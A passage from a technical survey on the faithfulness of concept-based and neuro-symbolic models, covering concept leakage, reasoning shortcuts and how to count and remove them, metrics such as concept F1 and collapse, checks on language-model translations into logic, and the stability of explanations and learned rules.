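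- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Given everything else in the representation, the correctable part tells as much about the answer as the true concept does given the other true concepts. (The subscript −i means "all concepts except i".)

In the biopsy example, leakage would be harmless if the model stored the signs of spread separately from the tumour grade, so that a doctor could correct the grade without changing what the model stored about spread.

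To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. He tested it on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A leaky model with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also benefited from corrections. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' classifiers. On average, 4.3 were the same, about as many as for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. He asks why the leaky model should count as less interpretable.

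One answer is that none of these measurements shows how much the unnamed values contribute. Five named concepts can have the largest weights and still contribute less in total than 500 unnamed values with small weights. If the five weights were 2, the other 500 were 0.1, and every value were 1, the named concepts would contribute 10 to the total and the unnamed values 50. SIS would measure this contribution more directly. The accuracy figures already imply that the leaky model was right and the other model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, and the leaky model's 22 concepts may not show why.

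Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this kind of objection that any model with incomplete concepts can explain its predictions only partially. That is true when the goal is to explain why the bird belongs to the species. But when the goal is to explain why the *model* gave its answer, a model that uses only its displayed concepts can fully account for the step from concepts to answer, even if the answer is wrong, while a leaky model cannot. Leakage can therefore reduce faithfulness even when the gain in accuracy makes it worth having.

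Benign leakage is also hard to guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing, that his two conditions do not ensure a response, and that optimising localization directly is often intractable. Extra channels may also not make up for a missing concept. In the robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues, 40% of test robots had types of feet absent from the training data. A probe fitted to such robots could recover the shape of their feet from the concept embedding model's internal values with 99% accuracy, but the model's own classifier had never learned to use the information in that form and made little use of it.

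Other researchers accept part of the defence. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that leakage about the answer can be useful if designers control it well, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign and do not want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They want developers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts. Developers would do this by reporting the model's accuracy alongside the probe's accuracy, the bypass gap, and the accuracy that the true concepts support.

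## Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Even without leakage, which adds extra information to a concept score, the score can track a different concept from the one it is named after, as when the "red light" score rises in response to pedestrians. The reasoner then applies correct rules to misnamed concepts, so the explanation is logically valid but has false premises.

### Every answer right and every digit wrong

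The smallest example has two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Suppose the network classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Images | Network's reading | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a 0 followed by a 1, the model's proof is that the first digit is 1, the second is 0, and 1 and 0 differ, so the label is 1. The reasoning is valid, and the model did compute its answer this way, but both statements about the images are false. Flipping either digit inside the model changes the answer as the rule predicts, so a simple intervention test does not detect the error. More data would not help either, because the table already contains every possible case.

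The error would show if the label were the sum of the digits, because the network would answer 2 for two images of 0. Marconato and colleagues describe a general test, due to Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, for tasks in which the same network processes each image separately. The test considers only inputs whose concepts are all equal, and a task passes if each concept value gives a different label. XOR fails because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give the label 0, while addition passes because they give 0 and 2. If a task passes and the training data include all combinations of concepts, a low label error guarantees a low concept error, but the guarantee is weak. With two images, the bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of the label error, so a label error of 1% allows a concept error of roughly 10%, times a constant.

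### The ambulance in numbers

The car that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes no driving mistakes. Suppose that 30% of its images show a red light, 10% show a pedestrian, and the other 60% show neither. It reports a red light in 40% of images and stops in exactly those.

In an emergency, the ambulance that reuses this perception network must stop only for pedestrians. The network never predicts a pedestrian, so the ambulance always drives on. That decision is wrong in every image with a person in the road, which is 10% of the images, and right in the rest.

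A network that swaps the two concepts, classifying pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, would be just as accurate in the car. In the ambulance, it would drive at pedestrians and stop for red lights, so its decision would be right in only 60% of images.

Formal verification would not catch either fault if it relied on the same concepts. An engineer could correctly prove that the ambulance stops whenever "pedestrian" is true. Marconato and colleagues warn that the errors can also spread. A car that later learns a rule about stop signs may treat those as red lights too, since both mean "stop".

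### What makes a shortcut possible

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts:

L(p) = max L(p′) over all learnable p′, and p(C | X) ≠ p\*(G | X)

Here L is the log-likelihood of the training labels, X the input, C the predicted concepts and G the true ones. The condition on L excludes ordinary mistakes that further training would correct. A model that has learned a shortcut already maximizes L.

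The rules are one of four things that determine whether shortcuts exist. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule "twice the first plus the second" gives a different label for each of the four combinations, so the label determines the concepts. The rule "at least one is true" gives the same label for three of the combinations, so the model can confuse those three and still predict the right label.

Shortcuts also depend on the training data. Marconato and colleagues imagine a training set of just two additions, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could get both sums right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. To get 5 + 5 right, the network must read 5 correctly. It must then also read 4 and 3 correctly to get their sums with 5 right, and 2 correctly to get 3 + 2 right.

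The training objective can rule out some shortcuts. If a model must also redraw its input from the concepts, it can't give 2 and 5 the same name, because the shared name wouldn't determine which digit to draw. The model could still swap the names of two digits.

The last factor is the network's architecture. A network that processes both images together can classify the same handwritten digit differently depending on its neighbour, which can't happen if the network processes each image separately.

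In the 2023 experiments, changing the architecture cut the share of models that took a shortcut from nearly all to none. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* trained models with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, on every combination of three binary digits. The label was 1 if the number of ones was odd. All 30 near-optimal models of each kind had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, the share was between 83% and 100%. When each predicted concept could depend only on its own digit, the share fell to zero on both tasks. One way to impose this restriction is to use the same network for every digit. If that network swapped 0 and 1, it would do so in all three digits, which turns an odd number of ones into an even number, so the model would get the labels wrong.

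### Counting the shortcuts of a task

It is possible to count shortcuts before training anything. Let g be a combination of true concepts, β(g) the answer that the rules give for it, and α a map from true combinations to predicted ones. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of learnable maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The subtraction removes the intended map, which leaves every concept as it is.

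If the training data include every combination and the network can learn any map, it can map each combination to any combination with the same answer. An answer with M combinations therefore contributes a factor of M^M to the number of valid maps. In the two-digit XOR task, each label has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 valid maps, 15 of them shortcuts. The car's rule, with red light and pedestrian as its only concepts, has one combination for "go" and three for "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 valid maps, 26 of them shortcuts.

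The same formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ valid maps for adding two digits from 0 to 9. If the same network processes each digit separately, only the intended map remains for addition, but XOR still has one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1. The count therefore depends on both the task and the type of network. It also doesn't measure how likely training is to end in a shortcut.

These counts include only maps that turn each true combination into a single prediction. A model can also mix several shortcuts, giving each some probability. For probabilistic reasoners such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues report that a count of zero also rules out these mixtures, provided the true concepts can be recovered from the input and determine the label.

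Realistic tasks are too big for counting by hand. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program called countrss, which writes the condition as a logical formula and counts its solutions with a solver, approximately if necessary. With three binary digits and complete training data, it found 6 solutions when the label is 1 only if all digits are 1, and 24 when the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Both totals seem to include the intended map. Three digits can be put in 6 orders, and neither label depends on the order. The odd-or-even label also stays the same if any two digits are flipped. Flipping no digits or one of the three pairs gives 4 options for each order, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 solutions. With a single training example, the count for the odd-or-even label rose to 192.

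Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check only whether any shortcut exists, using a program that searches for a reading of the concepts that satisfies all the rules but differs from the intended one. If it finds one, a second program adds fixed concept values until only the intended reading is left. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, as is checking one extracted rule against a neural network.

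Swapping concepts two at a time can miss wrong readings that still satisfy the rules. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each digit after the first is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but reading the images as 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 satisfies them all.

A verdict of "no shortcuts" depends on which readings the search allows. One of Takemura and colleagues' examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If no two digits can be read as the same number, only the intended reading fits. DeepProbLog doesn't impose this restriction, and without it two more readings fit. In one, 2, 3 and 4 are read as 3, 2 and 3, and in the other they are read as 4, 1 and 2. The program can search with or without the restriction, so a report of its result should state which was used.

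### Scoring concepts against their true labels

When true concept labels exist, the obvious measure is *concept accuracy*, the share of concept values that the network gets right. It can look good when a concept is rare. The alternative is F1, which for one concept is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Researchers usually average F1 over the concepts and call the result macro F1. For the car whose network labels pedestrians as red lights, "red light" has hits in 30% of images, false alarms in 10% and no misses, so its F1 is 60/70 ≈ 0.86. "Pedestrian" has no hits, so its F1 is 0 and the average is 0.43. Accuracy is 90% for both concepts, even though the network cannot detect pedestrians.

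A *confusion matrix* shows which mistakes the network makes. It has a row for each true concept and a column for each predicted one, and each cell gives the share of cases with that combination. For this car, all the cases in the "pedestrian" row are in the "red light" column, meaning the network labels every pedestrian as a red light. Someone reusing the network most needs to know this pattern, and neither accuracy nor F1 shows it.

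*Concept collapse*, a metric from Bortolotti and colleagues, measures how far a network merges different concepts into one. For a confusion matrix with m columns, of which the network uses p at least once,

collapse = 1 − p/m

The car's images show three situations (red light, pedestrian, neither), but the network predicts only two of them, so collapse is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. The table compares this network with one that swaps the two concepts.

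| | Correct network | Reads pedestrians as red lights | Swaps the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average concept accuracy | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Average concept F1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Ambulance's accuracy in emergencies | 100% | 90% | 60% |

Measuring collapse does not reveal the swap, because the network still uses every name. Once someone has found a swap, it is easy to repair by exchanging the two names, but merged concepts need retraining because the output no longer distinguishes them.

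Faults in the labels, such as the species-wide labels in the bird dataset, affect all these scores, and a network that scores well on one collection of images may score poorly on another. An average over many concepts can also hide a failure on an important one. With 21 driving concepts, a network that detects 20 perfectly but never detects a pedestrian has an average F1 of 0.95.

### What rsbench found

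Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts, to measure how often models learn those shortcuts. Its arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits, and its logic tasks include random formulas over binary digits and patterns of coloured shapes. Its driving tasks are BDD-OIA, which consists of real dashcam images, and SDD-OIA, a computer-generated version that lets researchers choose what each scene contains.

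One of the arithmetic tasks, MNAdd-EvenOdd, restricts training to pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits. Because 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both equal 12, for example, a model trained on the sums could confuse even digits with odd ones. In Kand-Logic, the model must decide whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The table gives averages over ten training runs without concept labels.

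| Task | System | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

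On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right while using only about half of the ten digits. The fourth row shows that the collapse score can miss poorly learned concepts in a trained model. The model in that row has a perfect collapse score of 0.00, but its concept F1 is only 0.35.

Bortolotti and colleagues also ran the ambulance test on SDD-OIA. Under the emergency rules, label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. A concept bottleneck model given labels for about 700 training examples had the best concept F1, at 0.61, but its label F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.45. The researchers think better concepts were not enough because the linear layer that turned them into answers was too simple for the task.

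These results are from 2024, and rsbench deliberately uses tasks with many shortcuts. The results show that common hybrid systems can learn shortcuts under standard training, but not how often deployed systems learn them.

### Attempts to remove shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. This can fail if the labels cover only some combinations, because a flexible network can learn those and get the rest wrong. In the 2023 experiments on adding even and odd digits, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.1% with a few concept labels alone, and also with only a penalty that encouraged it to use all the digits. Using both raised it to 88%, and adding a reconstruction penalty raised it to 96%. No combination worked equally well for all three systems.

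*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) aims to use fewer labels by defining each concept with a handful of labelled examples. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the average of the lists for a concept's examples is that concept's prototype. A new image gets the concept whose prototype is nearest. If each concept's images form a separate cluster, one labelled example per concept cuts the number of possible shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. Concepts that look alike or usually appear together may not form such clusters.

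Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share concepts. In 2023, the three systems had a concept F1 of about 0% when trained on three pairs of digits with only their sums as labels, and at least 98% with both sums and products. The result depends on which tasks and examples are chosen. If products are added to the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading remains. A third label, for whether the first digit is larger, would rule out that swap.

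In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) change the reasoner instead. They put the rules and constraints into a single matrix and compare several kinds of fuzzy logic, which send different training signals to the network. They conclude that the way designers connect the rules to the network strongly affects whether it learns shortcuts.

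The survey by Marconato and colleagues, revised in August 2026, lists ten strategies for preventing shortcuts and the tasks on which researchers had tried them. Several prevent all shortcuts in digit addition. Researchers had tried four on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images: concept labels, prototypes, labels inferred backwards from the answer, and encouraging varied concepts. None of the four prevented all shortcuts there. In 2023, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on BDD-OIA from 39% to 61% but lowered its label F1 from 71% to 68%.

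### Without concept labels

Without concept labels, one can't compute concept accuracy but can still train several models on the same task and compare their concepts. All models that fit the task labels perfectly must agree on the concepts if the task has no shortcuts, but different models will probably find different shortcuts if it has many.

The usual measure is the entropy of the averaged predictions,

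H( (1/r) Σ pⱼ(C | x) )

for r models, where pⱼ(C | x) is the probability that model j gives to each combination of concepts for input x. Suppose one car network reports a pedestrian as a pedestrian and another reports a red light, both with certainty. The average puts half the probability on each, so the entropy is 1 bit. Both models are certain that the car should stop. High entropy about the concepts together with certainty about the answer is a warning that the answer does not settle the concepts.

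A single network's own uncertainty is less useful, because many hybrid systems treat concepts as independent. Suppose an image could show a red light or a pedestrian, and a network gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of at least one is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training on the label "stop" pushes this probability towards 1, and the network can get there by raising the probability of either concept to 1, even though nothing in the data favours that choice. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 result by van Krieken and colleagues that the independence assumption prevents models from representing this kind of uncertainty correctly.

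Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. The two-digit XOR task with a shared network has only two solutions, the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1. If five networks each had an even chance of learning either, all five would agree one time in 16, and half of those times they would agree on the swap. If training favours one shortcut, agreement on it is even more likely.

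Disagreement also shows where a few labels would help most. Takemura and colleagues give an example with images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in which the only training sums are 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. If each digit gets a different name, eight readings fit. Learning the true value of the first image leaves two readings, and learning the second as well leaves one. In general, ruling out k shortcuts when there are r possible names takes at least log(k + 1) / log r labels. Here r is 4 and k is 7, which gives 1.5, so at least two labels are needed. A task with less convenient rules can require a label for every concept value on which the readings disagree.

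### When a language model writes the formula

A language model that translates a question for a solver can cause the same problem in text. Marra and colleagues point out that formal guarantees apply to what the user wanted only if the formal version captures it.

The sentence "Only residents may park here" means that anyone who may park is a resident. It doesn't mean that every resident may park, since residents might also need a permit. If we know only that Ana is a resident, the right answer to whether she may park is "cannot tell". But if the language model writes the rule the wrong way round, as "anyone who is a resident may park", the solver derives "yes" from that rule, and every step of its proof is valid.

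The easiest score for translations is *execution success*, the share of formulas that the solver can run without an error. It detects missing brackets and undefined symbols but does not detect errors in meaning, so the reversed rule passes.

Researchers can also check the solver's final answers, which is the counterpart of label accuracy and has the same weakness. If the question is about Carla, and nobody knows where she lives, the correct rule and the reversed one both give "cannot tell", so the wrong translation counts as a success. *Moxia*'s count of correct answers that came with a derivation has a similar limit, because it does not separately test whether each computation trace began with the problem as stated.

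*Equivalence to a reference formula* compares the translation with an expert's. For simple formulas, a program can check whether the two agree on every combination of true and false. The correct parking rule is false only for a non-resident who may park, and the reversed rule is false only for a resident who may not, so they disagree on two of the four combinations and are not equivalent.

If translations earned partial credit for the share of combinations they match, the reversed rule would score 50%. Wrong translations of longer formulas can score much higher. A rule that joins ten conditions with "and" is true in one of 1,024 combinations, so a translation that is always false would score 99.9%. Fidelity has the same problem when one answer is much more common than the other.

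The comparison also has to match up the symbols, because the language model may write "lives_here" where the expert wrote "resident". If the program tries every pairing and keeps the one with the best score, it can pair the model's "resident" with the expert's "may park" and vice versa, so that a reversed rule matches the reference perfectly. This is a reasoning shortcut inside the metric, and fixing the symbol names in advance prevents it.

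An expert's formula also captures only one reading of the sentence, and an ambiguous sentence may have another that is just as good. For first-order logic, which can express "everyone" and "someone", no program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent, so a checker may have to stop without an answer or test only small examples.

*Translation back to text* needs no reference. A language model turns the formula into a sentence, and a person or program compares it with the original. If the same model translates in both directions, its errors can cancel out. For example, a model that confuses "only residents" with "all residents" may turn "Only residents may park here" into the reversed rule, then translate that rule back into the original sentence, so the comparison misses the error. A different model, given only the formula, provides a better check. Even then, a comparison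 based on shared words would barely penalise "Residents may park here", which differs from the original by one word.

*Human review* can catch all of these errors, but the reviewer has to read logical notation, and familiar names such as "resident" and "may_park" make a wrong formula look right, so the reviewer is again judging plausibility. Reviewers can do better with concrete cases. For example, a solver would show that the reversed rule does not forbid a non-resident from parking, and a reviewer who knows no logic could see that this contradicts the sign. The cases have to be ones where likely mistranslations give different answers, since a case like Carla's would not reveal the error.

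## Stability of explanations

Training several networks on one task and comparing their concepts can expose a doubtful concept without any labels. A similar comparison works for explanations. An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should hardly matter changes slightly. Researchers use the word for three different properties:

- *Stability under small changes of the input*: two nearly identical images get nearly identical explanations from the same model.
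- *Stability under retraining*: the explanation stays much the same after someone trains the model again with another random seed or another sample of the data.
- *Stability under repeated runs*: the model and the input stay the same, and only the explainer's own random choices change. LIME, for example, fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs can rank the features differently.

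An explainer can do well on one of these kinds of stability and badly on another, so a claim of stability means little unless the paper states what was changed. Some papers also use "stable" in a different sense. *ANDRE* (2026), which presents a differentiable rule learner, uses it to mean robustness to wrong training labels. The learner still recovered 9 of 14 true rules when trained with such labels.

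### Small changes of the input

Let Φ(x) be the list of importance scores that an explainer gives for input x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the *local Lipschitz estimate*:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The estimate is the fastest rate at which the explanation changes near x. Yeh and colleagues use *maximum sensitivity*, which leaves out the division:

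S(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

If both use the same radius, S is at most L times that radius.

Let Φ be the gradient scores from the earlier example of the stopping car: 0.8 for a red light with probability 0.9, and 0.1 for a pedestrian with probability 0.2. Each score is 1 minus the other concept's probability, so if the pedestrian probability rises to 0.3, the scores become 0.7 and 0.1. The input and the explanation both change by 0.1, so the ratio is 1. Every other change gives the same ratio, so L is 1, and S is 0.1 for a radius of 0.1.

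Suppose the display instead gives a score of 1 to every concept with a probability of at least 0.5, and 0 to the rest. With the pedestrian at 0.49, a rise of 0.01 changes the scores from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so the ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100. At 0.499, a rise of 0.001 is enough, and the ratio is 1,000. L can grow without limit, while S stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer S partly for this reason and partly because random sampling is enough to estimate it.

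Both scores are maximums, so a search that misses the worst neighbour makes the explainer look more stable than it is. Multiplying all the importance scores by ten also makes both maximums ten times larger. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is right for every use, and they only compare methods with one another. When the inputs are categories and tiny changes make no sense, they compare x with nearby real examples from the test set.

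In their 2018 experiments, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The researchers also searched for a tiny change to a photograph of a dog that would disrupt a gradient-based explanation. The network's probability for the breed only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked remarkably different.

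Some of this variation comes from the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on L for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, and for a variant of LIME. The limit for both is the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. With a steepest gradient of 4 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 4. Doubling the steepest gradient doubles the limit, even with the same explainer.

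### Comparing two sets of rules

One can subtract one list of importance scores from another, but not one rule set from another. Measuring the stability of rules therefore takes a separate definition of distance. The simplest ones count shared rules. For rule sets A and B,

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice similarity = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. Two sets of three rules that have two in common get 2/4 = 0.5 from Jaccard and 4/6 ≈ 0.67 from Dice. With more than two training runs, researchers usually average over all pairs. If one set is much larger than the other, both scores are low even when the larger contains the smaller. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared rules by the size of the smaller set, would be 1 in that case.

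All three scores treat rules as equal only if they are written the same way. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example "person and nose, or not person and nose", which simplifies to "nose". In general, the set {a and b; a and not b} gives the same answer as {a} on every input, since b is either true or false. But the two sets have no rule in common, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, the same as for two sets of unrelated rules.

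The count can give partial credit for similar rules. *Seqret* (2025), which mines rules from sequences of events, scores the similarity of two patterns by the items they share in the same order, and matches each rule with its closest counterpart. If each condition is treated as an item, "a and b" and "a" get a score of 0.67.

A more direct way is to compare the cases that the rules cover:

coverage similarity = (cases covered by both sets) / (cases covered by at least one)

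The table applies the three approaches to rules about two yes-or-no concepts, with all four combinations equally common.

| Rule sets | Shared rules (Jaccard) | Partial credit | Coverage similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a and b; a and not b} and {a} | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| {a and b} and {a} | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| {a} and {b} | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| {a and b} and {a and not b} | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Counting shared rules cannot tell these pairs apart. Partial credit gives 0.50 to the last pair, although no case ever satisfies both rules.

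A weakness of coverage is that it depends on which cases one counts. If a and b always occur together in the test data, {a} and {b} cover the same cases and get a perfect score of 1, even though they are different reasons. Counting every combination of concepts, including those absent from the data, lowers the score to 0.33. A perfect score then proves that the two sets are logically equivalent. With many concepts, there are too many combinations to list, so one has to use a sample.

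Like fidelity, the share of cases on which two rule sets agree is misleading when one answer is rare. For example, two rule sets that each flag 20 of 1,000 payments, with none in common, agree on 96% of payments but have a coverage similarity of 0.

### How much learned rules vary

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* measured both fidelity and stability for a hybrid model that learns logical formulas over concepts. The researchers trained the model on five different portions of each dataset and scored consistency by how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas. For comparison, they also scored decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, which learn rules without a neural network.

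| Task | Fidelity of the hybrid's formulas | Consistency: hybrid | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery in intensive care | 79.1% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 30.5% |
| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 90.9% | 46.3% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.6% | 100% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Bird species | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 42.9% |

The bird formulas matched their own networks almost perfectly, yet only about a third of their concepts recurred from one training run to the next. The methods without a network did little better on birds, which suggests the data allow many different sets of rules. The digit task has an obvious definition, and the hybrid found it every time. The tree's low score on digits may be due to wording, since "1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" and "anything but 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" mean the same for a single digit but share no concepts. The score also ignores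 how the concepts combine, so "stop if there is a red light" and "go if there is a red light" would count as fully consistent.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, compared rules across random seeds. Liu trained eight networks with different seeds on each of two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. Each measurement, such as the pole's angle, was divided into four ranges, giving 256 possible situations for the pole and 4,096 for the arm. A situation became a rule if a network was in it at least eight times and took the same action at least 70% of the time.

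The average Jaccard similarity between seeds was 0.56 for the pole and 0.10 for the arm. For the pole, all eight rule sets had 38 situations in common and agreed on the action in each. For the arm, they had two in common and disagreed on both. But all eight arm networks got the lowest possible score, so their low overlap shows only that they failed in different ways.

The pole result casts more doubt on overlap scores. Liu took two networks whose rule sets had a similarity of 0.58 and no conflicting rules, and compared their actions in 10,000 new states. The networks chose the same action in 51.4% of those states. Guessing each network's more common action would have been right in 51.3%. The agreement was probably this low because the rules described the networks only loosely. Up to 30% of a network's logged actions could contradict its own rule. Liu's study is small and covers two simple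 tasks, but one counterexample is enough to show that similar rule sets do not guarantee similar models.

Instability is partly a matter of what the learner optimises. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, extracted rules from collections of decision trees rather than from neural networks. On one dataset, they built sets of nine rules from five different training samples:

| Method | What it selects for | Rules found in all five sets | Variance explained on new data |
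|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | Rules that recur most often | 2 | 74% |
| RuleFit | Accuracy | 0 | 85% |
| MOSS | Both | 4 | 83% |

MOSS looks for the most accurate rule set among those whose rules recur often enough when the trees are built from resampled data. Over about 30 datasets, one version of it was nearly three times as stable as FIRE, a leading method that selects for accuracy, but lost about 2% of the variance explained. This trade-off is good when the rules are themselves the model, but riskier when they are meant to explain an existing network, because the rules that recur most often may not be the ones the network follows.

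Many papers on hybrid rule learners report how accuracy varies between runs, but two runs with the same accuracy can have different rules. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trained each model 30 times and gives the spread of F1 scores. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) selects the best of four seeds for its main results and gives the spread of loss and accuracy separately. When a paper prints only the best run's rules, readers cannot see what the other runs learned.

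*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) measures how consistent a randomised extractor is across repeated runs. A language model converted the same 90 paragraphs of a lending policy into rules five times. Of the 37 distinct rules it produced, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. The researchers kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs. This vote removes occasional errors but not those the model repeats every time. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which has language models select genes from experimental data, therefore measures agreement between runs separately from agreement with a reference list.

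### Whether a faithful explanation should be stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons to want stability. An explanation meant to hold around an input should stay roughly the same for nearby inputs, and people can use it to predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs only if it still applies to them. Yeh and colleagues show mathematically that if an explanation varies much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity (its error in predicting the effect of changes to the input) must be large somewhere nearby.

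Their experiments partly support the link. On handwritten digits, averaging a gradient explanation over noisy copies of the image cut its maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on the ImageNet photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, was also the least stable, with a sensitivity of 1.33. The other methods had sensitivities between 0.41 and 1.16 and infidelities between 0.15 and 0.25. The method with the lowest infidelity had an advantage because it was designed to minimise infidelity for the deletions used in the test. Even so, choosing the most stable method would have meant rejecting the one that best predicted how the network responded.

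The simplest objection is that an explanation can be stable because it ignores the input. If the car's display always shows "red light", its local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both 0, repeated runs agree perfectly, and retraining changes nothing. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation gets the best possible value of their sensitivity score. Rule sets can be stable for the same reason. For the loan network that approves 95% of applications, an extractor that always prints "approve everyone" is perfectly stable across seeds and also has a fidelity of 95%.

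*Investigation of the evaluation techniques and tools used for model-specific XAI models* (Marbot, 2022) lists stability alongside a companion test, separability, which requires different explanations for different inputs. Separability would catch the constant display, but taken literally it is too strict, since two photographs of red lights should get the same explanation.

Faithful explanations also have to change when an input crosses a decision boundary. Suppose a car rounds the probability of each concept to yes or no before applying its rule. With no pedestrian in view, a rise in the red-light probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer from "go" to "stop". The reason changes from "no red light and no pedestrian" to "red light", so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong on one side of the boundary.

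A model's reason for an answer can change even when the answer stays the same. A bank might approve applicants under 25 if they have a guarantor and older applicants if they have a steady income. A woman with both applies the day before her 25th birthday and again the day after. The bank approves her each time, first because of the guarantor and then because of the income. Different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same answer therefore do not prove that the explainer is unfaithful.

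Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, using different bits of it in different images. They think an explanation can reasonably include the noise if the goal is debugging, but they want it to focus on what the model uses consistently if the goal is to learn about the subject of the images. A faithful explanation should include the noise, because it affected the model's answer.

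### Many equally good models

Retraining raises a further problem because a dataset can have many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. These models belong to a *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of the chosen kind whose error is at most L\* + ψ, where L\* is the lowest error that any such model can reach and ψ is a small tolerance. Liu and Mazumder note that models in this set can differ greatly in the features they use.

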